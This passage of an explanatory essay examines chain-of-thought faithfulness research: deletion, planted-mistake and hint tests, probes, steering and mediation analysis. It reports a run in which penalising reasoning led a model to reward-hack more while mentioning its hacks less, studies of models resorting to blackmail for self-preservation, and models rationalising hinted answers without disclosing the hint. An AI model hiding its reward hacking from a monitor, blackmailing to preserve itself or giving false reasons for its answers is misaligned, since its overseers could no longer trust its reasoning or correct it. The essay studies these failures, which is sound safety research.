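| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought it was cheating far less, but its solutions suggested it was cheating more.

The 61 percent is the fall in hacking-related terms, not in the number of hacks the model mentioned. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start and 126 at the end, in line with the rise in suspicious solutions. The model would then have mentioned about 80 hacks in its reasoning at the end, down from about 89, and left out about 46, up from about 11. On these assumptions, most of the fall in terms came from the model writing less about its hacks, and a monitor that needed only one mention could still have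 caught most of the hacks.

The figures support the content-level claim that the reasoning became less likely to disclose the strategy behind the solution. They come from comparing what the solutions did with what the reasoning mentioned. They provide no evidence for a token-level claim, because the share of unmentioned hacks would be the same whether a model planned a shortcut in vague terms and depended on that text, or wrote text that made no difference to its solution.

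In a comparable run where the process that applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate. The penalty on the reasoning therefore probably explains why the model mentioned them less and less in the other run, although two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a full-sized model. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

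## Does an unchanged answer show that the reasoning was false?

If a model gives the same answer after a researcher deletes or corrupts its reasoning, the reasoning seems not to have affected the answer. Some researchers go further and call it unfaithful. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, when an answer bypasses the text, the text "no longer represents the computation that produced it". Lanham and colleagues made a weaker claim, that when reasoning doesn't change the answer, there is "no strong reason to believe" that it is faithful. An unchanged answer usually supports this weaker claim, but concluding that the reasoning is unfaithful requires an extra assumption.

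### From an unchanged answer to an unfaithful text

The argument for the stronger claim has four steps:

1. The answer stayed the same after the edit.
2. So the answer did not depend on the text.
3. So some other process inside the model produced the answer.
4. So the text does not describe the process that produced the answer.

Step 2 can fail if the model used two ways to reach the answer or corrected a planted mistake. Step 4 is the larger problem because it doesn't follow even if the first three steps are true. The text can correctly describe how the model produced its answer even if the model didn't use the text to produce it.

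In a hypothetical example, a researcher asks two models which language most people in Paris speak. Both write "Paris is in France, and most people in France speak French", and both answer French. The first model works out the country from the city, then the language from the country. The second has only learned to associate "Paris" with "French". The text accurately describes only the first model's computation. If the researcher deletes the text, both models still answer French, so the test can't distinguish the models.

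Nostalgebraist describes the first model's situation in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* with a different diagram:

**written reasoning ← actual reasoning → answer**

In this case, the model has already worked out what it states in the text and the answer. The stated considerations led to the answer, so the content-level claim is true, but the text itself did not affect the answer, so the token-level claim is false.

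How much an unchanged answer should count against a text depends on how often the answer would stay the same after the edit if the text were accurate. Suppose a researcher initially gives a text a 50 percent chance of being accurate. On a hard question, the answer might stay the same 10 percent of the time if the text is accurate and 80 percent of the time if it isn't. An unchanged answer would then lower the probability that the text is accurate to 11 percent. On an easy question, the two figures might be 95 and 98 percent, and the probability would fall only to 49 percent.

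### The Paris thought experiment

Nostalgebraist's essay casts the reader as the subject of an imagined psychology experiment. The experimenter asks which language is most commonly spoken in Paris, then switches on a machine that takes control of the subject's voice. The subject hears themselves say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian, then begin a new sentence, "The language most commonly spoken in Paris is". The machine then switches off, and the subject has to finish the sentence.

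Subjects can stay consistent with what their own voice has just said only by answering "Italian", which they know is false. People who value honesty would probably tell the truth and say "French". The experimenter would then record that their answer did not follow from their stated reasoning, and call them unfaithful.

Nostalgebraist concludes that it may not be desirable for a model's answer to depend only on its text, since in cases like this the model would have to give a wrong answer when it can already get the right one. Nostalgebraist also concludes that the test may reveal little about reasoning that models write on their own, because a model that can already get the right answer wouldn't have written the mistake.

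The thought experiment applies to planted mistakes but not to truncation, which removes words without adding false ones. If the answer stays the same after truncation, the model must have been able to produce it without the rest of the text.

### Mistakes the model would not have written

When a model ignores a planted mistake without comment, the edited text misdescribes how the model reached its answer. But the researcher wrote the false part, so this can't show that the original text was false.

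James Chua, who co-wrote a study of hints with Evans, tried Lanham and colleagues' tests with his own colleagues and found the results hard to interpret. In a comment on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, Chua objected that the tests force the model to answer immediately. A model might normally write that it had made a mistake and would ignore it, but here it has no chance to, and the researcher then counts the unchanged answer as unfaithful.

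This is true of truncation and of the step-by-step scores by Zhao and colleagues and by Ye and colleagues. In Lanham and colleagues' test with planted mistakes, the model does continue its reasoning, but the score compares only the final answers, so a model that corrects the mistake in writing counts the same as one that ignores it.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* defends planted mistakes on practical grounds. Models increasingly work from text they did not write, such as search results, tool output or another model's reasoning. Any of these may contain errors, so it is useful to know whether such errors change the answer. That is a reason to run the test, but it concerns how the model responds to outside text rather than whether the model's own reasoning is accurate.

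*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses resampling instead of planting mistakes. The model writes the continuation many times, and the researchers select versions with the property they want to study. In decision-making tasks, artificial edits had small and unstable effects compared with resampling. An answer may therefore stay the same after an artificial edit even though a change in the model's own words would have altered it.

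Resampling improves step 2 of the argument but not step 4. Macar and colleagues also studied scenarios in which a model may resort to blackmail, and found that sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether it did. They take this to suggest that such sentences don't meaningfully drive the blackmail. But a concern for self-preservation could still have influenced the model before it wrote the sentence, and would remain if the model wrote something else.

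### Why larger models look less faithful

Lanham and colleagues' conclusion that larger models write less faithful reasoning on most tasks rests on how often a model gives the same answer with and without written reasoning. On questions with one correct option, a model that does well both ways has to give the same answer most of the time. If $a_0$ is its accuracy without reasoning and $a_1$ its accuracy with reasoning, then

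$$\text{share of matching answers} \;\geq\; a_0 + a_1 - 1.$$

On ARC Easy, the 175-billion-parameter model scored 96 percent both with and without chain-of-thought reasoning, so at least 92 percent of its answers had to match, regardless of its reasoning. On ARC Challenge, the minimum was 78 percent. On the algebra questions in AQuA, its scores of 28 and 43 percent were too low to guarantee any matches. The minimum rises as models become more accurate, which makes them look less faithful.

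Samuel R. Bowman, one of the paper's authors, raised this problem in the LessWrong thread that announced the paper. Bowman wrote that the results don't clearly show faithfulness falling with size, "just that there's less affirmative evidence for faithfulness" in larger models. Part of the reason was that the measure required a model to make mistakes to demonstrate faithfulness, and any such test will work poorly on models that make few.

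Bowman still thought the results mattered. Deleting the text made less difference as models grew, so arguments for trusting it because the answer depends on it were no longer very compelling for large models. But the results didn't show that the text was misleading, for example by implying something false about how the model would answer if the question changed. Bowman considered tests that change the question, such as Turpin and colleagues', better suited to studying large models. Those tests had produced alarming results, so Bowman found the overall picture discouraging for anyone hoping to supervise models by reading ordinary chains of thought.

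Another commenter suggested comparing models of different sizes at points in training where they perform equally well, which would separate size from ability. Bowman asked what would depend on the answer, since in safety research "scale" usually stands for the best performance a developer can achieve. That is a fair point about which models matter most, but anyone asking whether large models describe their reasoning less accurately still has to distinguish less accurate descriptions from greater ability at the task.

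### A replication with open models

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the model-size experiment with the same eight tasks and the same measure on three families of open models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Two families showed a similar pattern, in which models above a certain size appeared less faithful as they grew. The turning point was at about 1 billion parameters for the Pythia models and somewhere below 7 billion for Llama 2, compared with 13 billion in the original experiment.

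The replication also revealed a flaw in the measure when applied to small models. The smallest Pythia model picked the same letter whatever the question was, so its answers with and without reasoning almost always matched, which made it look extremely unfaithful. The correct answer in the original TruthfulQA data is always A, and the model scored 100 percent on those questions without reasoning. When Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options, it scored 26 percent.

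To correct for this, they divided the percentage of matching answers by the percentage of times the model picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. A model that always picks A gets 100/100, or 1. A model that knows every answer also has 100 percent matching answers, but with four options its letter stays the same only a quarter of the time after shuffling, so it gets 100/25, or 4.

After the correction, the score closely followed accuracy. Before it, a straight line relating the two accounted for only 2.5 percent of the variation ($R^2 = 0.025$), but afterwards it accounted for 74 percent. Part of this comes from the correction itself, because a model that follows the content of the options will change its letter when they move, which raises its score. But Bentham and colleagues also tried a version with no division. They gave the options in one order without reasoning and in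 another order with reasoning, and the link with accuracy was even stronger ($R^2 = 0.862$). The effect is easy to see on ARC Easy:

| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Matching answers, same order of options | Matching answers, different order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 26% | 99% | 25% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 72% | 76% | 67% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 84% | 84% | 75% |
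| Llama 2, 70 billion | 91% | 91% | 89% |

When the order is different, the smallest model's matches fall to chance, and the other values in the column rise with accuracy. Bentham and colleagues conclude that researchers should be wary of using this measure for faithfulness. If the measure were valid, a model's explanations would become less faithful simply because the model got more questions right.

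Their results on addition were less clear. The 13-billion-parameter Llama model appeared the most faithful on both two-digit and three-digit sums, but Lanham and colleagues' explanation predicts that the most faithful size should change with difficulty. They compared only three sizes of Llama, so they could easily have missed a shift.

### Task difficulty

The replication leaves open whether difficulty itself makes answers depend on the text, or whether hard tasks differ from easy ones in some other way. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tries to separate the difficulty of the task from the kind of mistake. The table gives the share of planted mistakes that led Gemma-2-9B to a wrong answer:

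| Task | Changed number or operation | Misleading statement |
|---|---|---|
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| Multistep arithmetic (BIG-Bench Hard) | 64.5% | 18.6% |

Both kinds of mistake did more damage on the harder task. The size of a numerical error hardly mattered within each task, where adding 1 to a number had nearly the same effect as more than doubling it. Among the MMLU subjects, which share a format, the rate ranged from 7.5 percent for high-school psychology to 53.7 percent for "global facts".

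In a statistical analysis of 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8 percent of the explained deviance and the kind of mistake for 0.8 percent. These figures are less decisive than they sound, because the explained deviance may be much less than the total, and the four difficulty levels were groups of tasks that also differ in other ways. Within multistep arithmetic, the kind of mistake made a difference of 46 points.

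The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, where the rate was 12.4 percent on GSM8K and 65.5 percent on BIG-Bench Hard. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had much lower rates, from 2.7 to 16.8 percent, perhaps because it learned to check its work during training. The paper treats this model as a partial exception because its rate was lower on MMLU than on GSM8K. But the model was also more accurate on MMLU, so the result fits the pattern if difficulty is measured by the model's own accuracy.

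These rates measure how much the answers depend on the text, and some evidence suggests that the text is less accurate where answers depend on it more. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) labelled individual chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful and found a larger share of unfaithful ones on harder tasks. Larger models did better, though 15 to 25 percent of the strongest models' chains were still labelled unfaithful. A text intervention would tend to reverse these rankings, making hard tasks and smaller models look more faithful. The labels are imperfect too, since nobody can directly observe the process that the text should describe. Still, the disagreement suggests that the two methods measure different things.

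### Answers available before the reasoning

An unchanged answer is only indirect evidence that a model had settled on it early. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked inside the model for the answer before the model wrote anything. They used five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and four tasks, each with two possible answers, such as judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

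They recorded the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, at the last token before the reasoning. They averaged the states for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction, which serves as a simple probe, a tool for reading information from a model's internal states. The probe scores a new question's state by how closely it points in that direction. The table shows how well this worked for Gemma 2 9B. AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

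| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | AUC before the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe predicted the final answer best on tasks where writing out a chain of thought helped least. Its AUC on logical deduction ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 across the five models, which is consistent with models working out more of the answer in writing on that task.

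A model hasn't necessarily settled on an answer just because a probe can predict it. When Cox and colleagues replaced Gemma 2 9B's reasoning on the sports task with dots, 52 percent of the answers they tested changed, even though the probe had predicted answers on that task very well. But in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, dots changed at most 20 percent of the answers. When they instead replaced the reasoning with an argument for the wrong answer, more than half of the answers on anachronisms changed in every model. The models often followed this misleading text even though they rarely needed their own text to spot an anachronism.

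Cox and colleagues tested whether the direction affected the answer by steering the model, which means adding a multiple of the direction to its internal state at every token it generated. Steering the model away from answers it had got right often reversed them, and did so more often than pushes of the same size in a random direction. This comparison matters because a strong enough push in any direction can make a model guess, which reverses half its answers to yes-or-no questions.

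The steered models' reasoning went wrong in two main ways. In confabulation, the model invents a fact to support the new answer. One model wrote that the soccer player Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that he could plausibly have "shot a free throw". In non-entailment, the facts are true but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. A model might correctly write that Amari Cooper plays American football and that penalty kicks belong to soccer, then conclude that Cooper plausibly scored one. In a 2025 version of the experiment with Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4 labelled 31 of 69 steered answers to sports questions as confabulation and 34 as non-entailment.

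These experiments show that when researchers push a model towards an answer, its written reasoning can adapt to that answer or be ignored. They don't show that the model's reasoning is false without such a push. Steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge. In the one reasoning model they tried, the probe had some success but steering had little.

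In their reading, the direction seems to represent general concepts such as "impossible" rather than an answer like "A". That is also consistent with the written reasoning being accurate. A model might represent a sentence as implausible because it has already connected Messi with soccer and free throws with basketball. If it then writes down those two facts, it is accurately describing a computation it has already done.

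### Early answers in larger models

Cox and colleagues studied small models, but *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect of difficulty in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). On easy MMLU questions, a probe could decode the final answer from the model's internal states long before a monitor could identify it from the text. On difficult science questions from GPQA, the models did more of their reasoning as they wrote. Stopping generation once the probe was confident reduced the number of tokens by up to 80 percent on MMLU but only up to 30 percent on GPQA, with similar accuracy.

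Boppana and colleagues call the extra text "performative", which is a more serious charge than calling it unnecessary. If the model is already confident but the text weighs the options as though the question were still open, the text misrepresents the state of the model's reasoning, even if every fact in it is correct. They also found that the text changed course almost only in responses where the probe showed a large shift, so at least those passages seem to reflect real uncertainty.

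A much smaller experiment suggests that an early leaning isn't always final. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) told Qwen3-8B that a car wash was 100 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive there to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. Jo then used a second model, trained to answer questions about another model's internal states, to read 22 of the runs just before the recommendation. It read "walk" in 15 of them (68 percent), compared with 17 percent of readings on unrelated text. It also read "walk" in five of the six runs that went on to recommend driving, which suggests that reasoning occasionally overturned the early leaning. With one question and so few runs, this evidence is only suggestive.

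Jo describes the reasoning behind the wrong answers as advocacy for a choice the model had already made. Some of that reasoning may still have been accurate. If the model favored walking because short trips are usually better on foot, and wrote that the distance was short, it gave its real reason for the wrong answer.

### What the text loses when the answer doesn't need it

The weaker claim still matters because, when a model can produce the answer without its text, a correct answer isn't evidence that the text contains the right calculation. The text could contain invented facts or a method the model never used, and the answer would still be correct. Training that rewards only correct answers would then do little to discourage such errors.

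Barez and colleagues describe cases where a model makes an error in its reasoning, never corrects it in writing, and still gives the right answer. Following the written steps would not lead to that answer, so part of the computation must be missing from the text. The model wrote the error itself, so the objection that a planted mistake isn't the model's own reasoning doesn't apply. The mismatch between the steps and the answer is direct evidence against the faithfulness of that particular text, and it doesn't depend on the answer staying the same after an edit.

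Chua points out that if a model can add 10 and 10 without writing anything, a test that requires the answer to depend on the text can never show that the model's explanation is faithful. Chua wants to be able to show faithfulness even for such simple questions, since a model could in principle lie about them too. An unchanged answer to "10 + 10" gives a reader no reason to reject the explanation, but the reader also can't accept it on the grounds that the answer depended on the text.

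### Tasks and controls that can settle a case

An unchanged answer counts against the written reasoning only if the model can't answer reliably without writing. Researchers can check this by asking for the answer alone many times, with the options in different orders. Bürger and colleagues made a similar check when they selected their thyroid cases. If a model needs to write to solve a problem, but its answer doesn't change when a step is corrupted, something is wrong with the claim that the step was essential.

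The researchers then have to read what the model writes after the edit to check whether it corrected the mistake. If it returns to the right calculation without mentioning the mistake, they can resample the step to see whether the result was specific to the planted mistake. To compare models of different sizes, they need questions on which the models do equally well without reasoning.

When a model finds a question easy, researchers can test its stated reason by changing the question. For example, if the model writes that a sentence about Messi and free throws is implausible because he plays soccer, they can replace him with a basketball player. The model's answer should then change, even if it writes no reasoning. If the answer stays the same, the stated reason probably didn't decide the original answer.

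Another option is an unlearning test, which Bentham and colleagues proposed and Tutek and colleagues later carried out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* points out that this test requires the model to give the same answer with and without its reasoning, so it works in exactly the cases where deleting the text is uninformative. The steps that mattered most in the test often weren't the ones people found most plausible, so a reader's sense of which steps are important is a poor substitute for running it.

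Telling apart the two invented models that answered "French" would require a more precise test. A researcher could find the first model's internal state for France and replace it with the one for Italy. That model should then answer "Italian", as its text implies. The second model has no such intermediate step, so there would be nothing to replace. Brauer and colleagues did something similar when they copied internal states from one arithmetic question into another, but they knew in advance which intermediate results to look for. Finding the right states is much harder for a long argument about a medical diagnosis or a business decision.

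## Does an unmentioned hint show that the reasoning was false?

In hint studies, researchers usually count a model's reasoning as unfaithful if a hint changed the answer and the text doesn't disclose it. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (December 2025) that such reasoning may be incomplete without being unfaithful. A transformer spreads its computation over many layers and positions, so a short text in ordinary language has to leave most of it out, and the hint may be part of what is missing.

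They claim that an unmentioned hint doesn't prove a chain of thought unfaithful, not that every chain of thought is faithful. This is hard to deny, because a text can leave out a cause without saying anything false. Their larger claim is that incompleteness explains much of the unfaithfulness that hint studies have reported. To support it, they need evidence that the reasons given in these texts did influence the answers.

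### Leaving out a cause and stating a false one

*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of deception by language models, distinguishes three ways in which stated reasoning can mislead. In the shop example, where the hint is that a professor favours B, they might look like this:

| Fault | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Omission | It argues that customers react slowly to higher prices, which did help to decide the answer, and doesn't mention the professor. |
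| Pragmatic distortion | It makes the same argument at length and passes quickly over the road works, although it had equally good reasons to blame them. |
| Fabrication | It gives a reason that played no part in its choice, or writes that it ignored the professor when it didn't. |

A hint test gives the same result for the first two and for most cases of the third. The taxonomy classifies Turpin and colleagues' results as fabrication, while Zaman and Srivastava would classify many such results as omission. The hint's absence from the chain of thought is not enough to show which classification is correct.

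Part of the disagreement is about what "faithful" means. Barez and colleagues require completeness, so by their definition a text that leaves out a critical cause is unfaithful. But Zaman and Srivastava have also used a standard under which an explanation can be unfaithful because of what it says. In an earlier paper, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), they imagine a model that answers "No" to "Is Rihanna a researcher?" because it knows she is a singer. An explanation that cited the number of albums she has sold, or gave her the wrong occupation, would be unfaithful. By that standard, inventing reasons for a hinted answer makes a text unfaithful, whether or not it mentions the hint.

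If a hint points to a wrong option, any argument for that option must contain a false premise or a bad inference. That error counts against faithfulness only if the model didn't rely on it to choose its answer.

Two of Zaman and Srivastava's examples differ in whether the stated reasoning seems false or only incomplete. In one, a model had to say what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, it wrote that the path must be complete, or "closed", and answered correctly. When data attached to the question listed "open" as the answer, it wrote that the path must be unobstructed and that, "considering these points", it must be open. Because the model had used the right term without the hint, the double meaning of "open" probably did not cause it to change its answer. The text leaves out the hint and also seems to give a false account of why the model answered "open".

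The other example is about fossilised wood in an Arizona desert. Without a hint, a model wrote that trees had once grown there and that deserts lack trees, then concluded that the ancient environment was a desert. When a professor suggested "forest", it listed almost the same facts and chose forest. These facts are a good reason to choose forest, and the model may well have used them once the hint had pointed to that option. It is fair to call this explanation incomplete. A single pair of texts can't confirm either reading, since models also vary from run to run.

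### Texts that fail the hint test but pass another

Zaman and Srivastava ran their main experiments on three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and three sets of multiple-choice questions. The hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer listed in metadata, and black squares beside the suggested option. Each hint pointed to an option that the model had not chosen before. In line with earlier studies, the chain of thought did not mention the hint in around 80 percent or more of the cases where a model switched its answer, and in nearly all such cases when the hint was metadata or black squares.

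They then gave the failing texts two other tests. One replaced the whole text with three dots and counted it as faithful if the answer changed. The other was Tutek and colleagues' unlearning of single steps. For the professor hint, these shares of the usable texts passed:

| Model | ARC-Easy: dots | ARC-Easy: unlearning | OpenbookQA: dots | OpenbookQA: unlearning | StrategyQA: dots | StrategyQA: unlearning |
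|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39% | 65% | 30% | 94% | 18% | 84% |
| Llama-3-8B | 56% | 89% | 29% | 87% | 13% | 73% |
| gemma-3-4b | 45% | 34% | 15% | 13% | 0% | 0% |

They also tried two larger models on two of the tasks. With black squares on OpenbookQA, 72 percent of Qwen-3-32B's failing texts passed the dots test. With the metadata hint, Llama-3.3-70B passed it in 1 of 659 cases.

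The figures for Llama-3-8B come from only 58 of the 643 texts that failed the hint test. The unlearning test could not use the rest, largely because the model often wrote nothing, or only repeated an end marker, after seeing the hint. These empty texts still support Zaman and Srivastava's modest claim, because the hint test counts them as unfaithful even though they contain no statement that could be false.

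For the texts that do contain an argument, passing the dots test shows that the model needed the text to reach the hinted answer. This is a token-level fact, and the text could still have any of the three faults in the table above. The unlearning test comes closer to testing content because it checks whether the model relies on the information in a step. But a pass is still inconclusive if the step that produced it only states the answer, as the last numbered step does in several of the paper's printed examples.

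A later study suggests that passing a test of this kind may even be a bad sign. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, examined a related measure, which deletes one step at a time and records how much the answer's probability changes. They gave two small models mathematics questions. When a model got one wrong, they asked it again with a hint towards the right answer, and kept the texts in which it switched to that answer without mentioning the hint. They compared these with texts for questions the model had solved unaided.

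A working measure of faithfulness should usually score unaided solutions higher than hinted ones. In randomly chosen pairs with one text of each kind, the tested measure scored the unaided text higher only 39 percent of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 25 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B, where guessing would give 50 percent. Angdembay and colleagues explain that a model that can solve a problem will recover its answer after losing a step, while a model that needed a hint can't. The measure therefore gives a higher score to a text when the answer depends more heavily on it, even if the text is a rationalisation.

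The comparison is somewhat unfair to the measure, as they acknowledge, because the unaided solutions came from questions the model found easier. On a second attempt without the hint, the model also solved 59 percent of the questions that supposedly depended on it, so many of them may not have required the hint. Even so, given this result, we can't assume that a text that passes an editing test gives the model's real reasons.

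### Asking the same question many times

If a model leaves out a hint only because it can't include everything, it should mention the hint in some other attempt. Zaman and Srivastava reason that more attempts would not reduce genuine unfaithfulness. They sampled 128 texts for each question rather than letting models write longer ones, because a model may stop early anyway, and forcing it to continue could produce text unlike what it normally writes.

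Let $n$ be the number of these texts that end in the hinted answer and $c$ the number of those that disclose the hint. Their measure, *faithful@k*, is the chance that at least one of $k$ texts drawn from the $n$ discloses it, averaged over questions:

$$\text{faithful@}k = \text{average of } \left[1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

Suppose 50 texts end in the hinted answer and 5 of them disclose the hint. One text drawn at random has a 10 percent chance of disclosing it, but a random set of 16 has an 87 percent chance of including at least one that does.

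With the professor hint, gemma-3-4b scored close to 90 percent at 16 texts, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50 percent. With the metadata or black-square hints, the small models' scores hardly rose, except for Llama-3.2-3B on StrategyQA. Qwen-3-32B, the only model that reasoned at length, improved with all three hints, and most with the professor hint.

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness, and in their summary they attribute this to tight token limits. The experiment can't support that explanation because it varied the number of texts, not their length.

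They also discuss the worry that faithful@k picks out lucky cases. The hint may shape the reasoning in every run while the model only sometimes mentions it, or the model may be faithful only occasionally and the measure selects those runs. They accept that faithful@k can't separate these interpretations for a single question, but they argue that the overall pattern supports the first. The scores rise steadily with $k$, which they think random faithfulness would not produce. They add that random faithfulness should make the scores grow in a similar way for every hint, perhaps from different starting rates, but the professor curve rises sharply while the others stay almost flat.

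Neither reply works. The formula's value can't fall as $k$ grows, so the scores would rise under both interpretations. Different starting rates can also produce one steep curve and one flat one. On ARC-Easy, gemma-3-4b disclosed the professor's opinion in 246 of 1,427 switched answers (17 percent) and the metadata in 10 of 2,282 (0.4 percent). If every new text were an independent draw at those rates, the chance of at least one disclosure in 16 texts would be 95 percent for the professor and 7 percent for the metadata. Chance alone would therefore produce roughly the observed pattern.

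Repeated sampling shows that these models can disclose a professor's influence, and that one text without such a disclosure is weak evidence that a model consistently leaves it out. It provides little evidence about whether the texts that leave it out give the model's real reasons. Most users also see only one text, so if one in ten texts discloses the hint, nine in ten users won't learn about it.

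Zaman and Srivastava also acknowledge that their evidence doesn't separate two explanations. A model might reach the hinted answer by several routes at once, only one of which uses the hint, and write down a different one. Or it might have a single route that depends on the hint and leave the hint out of its written reasoning. In both cases, more samples would produce more disclosure of the hint, and telling the cases apart would require knowing which routes were active.

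### Direct and indirect effects

The third line of evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the written text.

Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the text the model writes for it. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint and $c_h$ the text written under the hint. A researcher can combine either question with either text and read off $p_h$, the probability that the model gives to the hinted option. The *natural direct effect* adds the hint but keeps the original text:

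$$\text{NDE} = \text{average of } \big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

The *natural indirect effect* leaves the hint out but supplies the text written under it:

$$\text{NIE} = \text{average of } \big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

In the shop example, suppose that without the professor's hint the model writes an argument about road works, and with it an argument about the price rise. The probability of B might then be:

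| | Original text (road works) | Text written under the hint (price rise) |
|---|---|---|
| No hint in the question | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Hint in the question | 0.40 | 0.85 |

The direct effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, and the indirect effect is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45. The total effect of the hint is 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.75, so 60 percent of it runs through a text that never mentions the professor.

The two parts add up to the total here because the hint adds 0.30 whichever text the model has. If the last cell were 0.95, the total would be 0.85 and the two formulas would leave 0.10 unexplained, because the hint and the text would reinforce each other. Statisticians can avoid this remainder by measuring the direct effect with the second text in place, as *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes* (2026) does for medical-style treatments. The direct effect is then 0.95 − 0.55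 = 0.40, and adding 0.45 gives 0.85. Zaman and Srivastava's two effects therefore shouldn't be read as shares of the total effect unless someone has checked that they add up to it.

The professor hint had an indirect effect clearly above zero for all three small models on all three tasks. The direct effect was larger for gemma-3-4b on two of the tasks, and the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two. The metadata hint acted mostly directly, while the black squares acted mostly through the text. The researchers suggest that metadata reveals the answer, so the model only has to justify it, while the subtler squares require more reasoning. Qwen-3-32B was an exception, since the text it wrote under the metadata hint slightly lowered the probability of the hinted answer.

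Zaman and Srivastava also looked for the hint inside the models. They used the logit lens, a method introduced by nostalgebraist in 2020 that translates a model's intermediate states into the words they most resemble. In chains of thought that never mentioned the professor, words such as "Stanford" and "professor" still appeared among the top five candidates at some positions, often near the word "answer", after a "however" or at the start of a numbered step. The hint was evidently available to the model as it wrote. Zaman and Srivastava note that one can't tell from this alone whether the hint affected the answer, so they added the mediation analysis.

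### What an indirect effect can show about content

These results are evidence that the text, and not only the hint, affects the answer, but they don't show that the text gives the model's real reasons. Each of the four probabilities depends only on the question and the text that the researcher supplies, not on why the model wrote that text. Suppose that in one run the model reached B by reasoning that customers react slowly to higher prices. In another, the professor's hint led it to B, and it wrote the same sentence only to justify that answer. The sentence would have the same indirect effect in both cases.

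We should therefore expect an indirect effect from a good rationalisation too. Zaman and Srivastava treat the effect as support for their first interpretation of faithful@k, on which the model encodes reasoning about the hint without expressing it. But a model would produce the same numbers if it generated a made-up but persuasive case for the professor's answer, and that text then raised its confidence in the answer.

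The effect might not depend on the argument. Several of the printed examples end by stating the option, as in "So, the answer is: A) Yes." If a researcher leaves such a line in the text when moving it to the question without the hint, the model can copy the letter. Garcia's experiments on answer lines suggest that small models often do this.

Macar and colleagues ran a version that is much less open to this objection. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and chose 40 MMLU questions on which a professor's hint made a particular wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they hand-picked one chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut it off after each sentence in turn, placed each resulting fragment after the same question without the hint, and had the model continue it 100 times.

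The longer the fragment, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Most of the rise came before the end, so the model can't just have been copying a final answer line. The written considerations themselves seem to have had some influence on the model, which was never given the hint.

Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. A related essay, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, gives the example of a sentence that a model would write 5 percent of the time without a hint and 10 percent with one. No single choice looks strange, but many small effects add up. The hint also seems to make the model less likely to reconsider, as the word "Wait" appeared 30 percent less often in hinted texts. The essay argues that models omit the hint unintentionally. Training rewards them for correct answers, and mentioning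 the hint usually doesn't help them reach one, so they don't mention it.

This is the best evidence for Zaman and Srivastava's view, because a nudged model may really use every consideration it writes down. But the incompleteness isn't harmless, because selecting facts to suit a conclusion counts as pragmatic distortion, and a reader will find it hard to notice. In the essay's informal tests, other models were given hinted texts and asked to find the flaw. Smaller models never found one, and leading models often agreed with the reasoning even when they could easily answer the question on their own.

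The study can't be used to estimate how common nudging is, because the researchers selected both the questions and the texts. It also can't rule out invented reasons, which might persuade an unhinted model just as well. A better test would again be to change the stated reason in the question, for instance by moving the shop's price rise from February to April, while leaving the professor's hint in place.

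### What people leave out

Nostalgebraist was not surprised that models fail to mention biasing features, because people hardly ever mention such things either. In a 2024 exchange with Reed, nostalgebraist described how someone in an online dispute first feels a need to defend a claim, perhaps to avoid looking foolish, then searches for arguments and posts a tidied version of the best one without mentioning that motive. Nostalgebraist offered the comment making this point as an example, since it had begun with a strained attempt to rescue part of the original essay.

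Models learn from text that people wrote, so we should expect them to leave out the same things people do unless someone asks for them. Nostalgebraist wondered whether asking would be enough, but it wasn't for the older models that Chua and Evans tried. Nostalgebraist also expected long reasoning to help, because it contains more of what people keep to themselves while they look for an argument. The higher disclosure rates of reasoning models fit that prediction.

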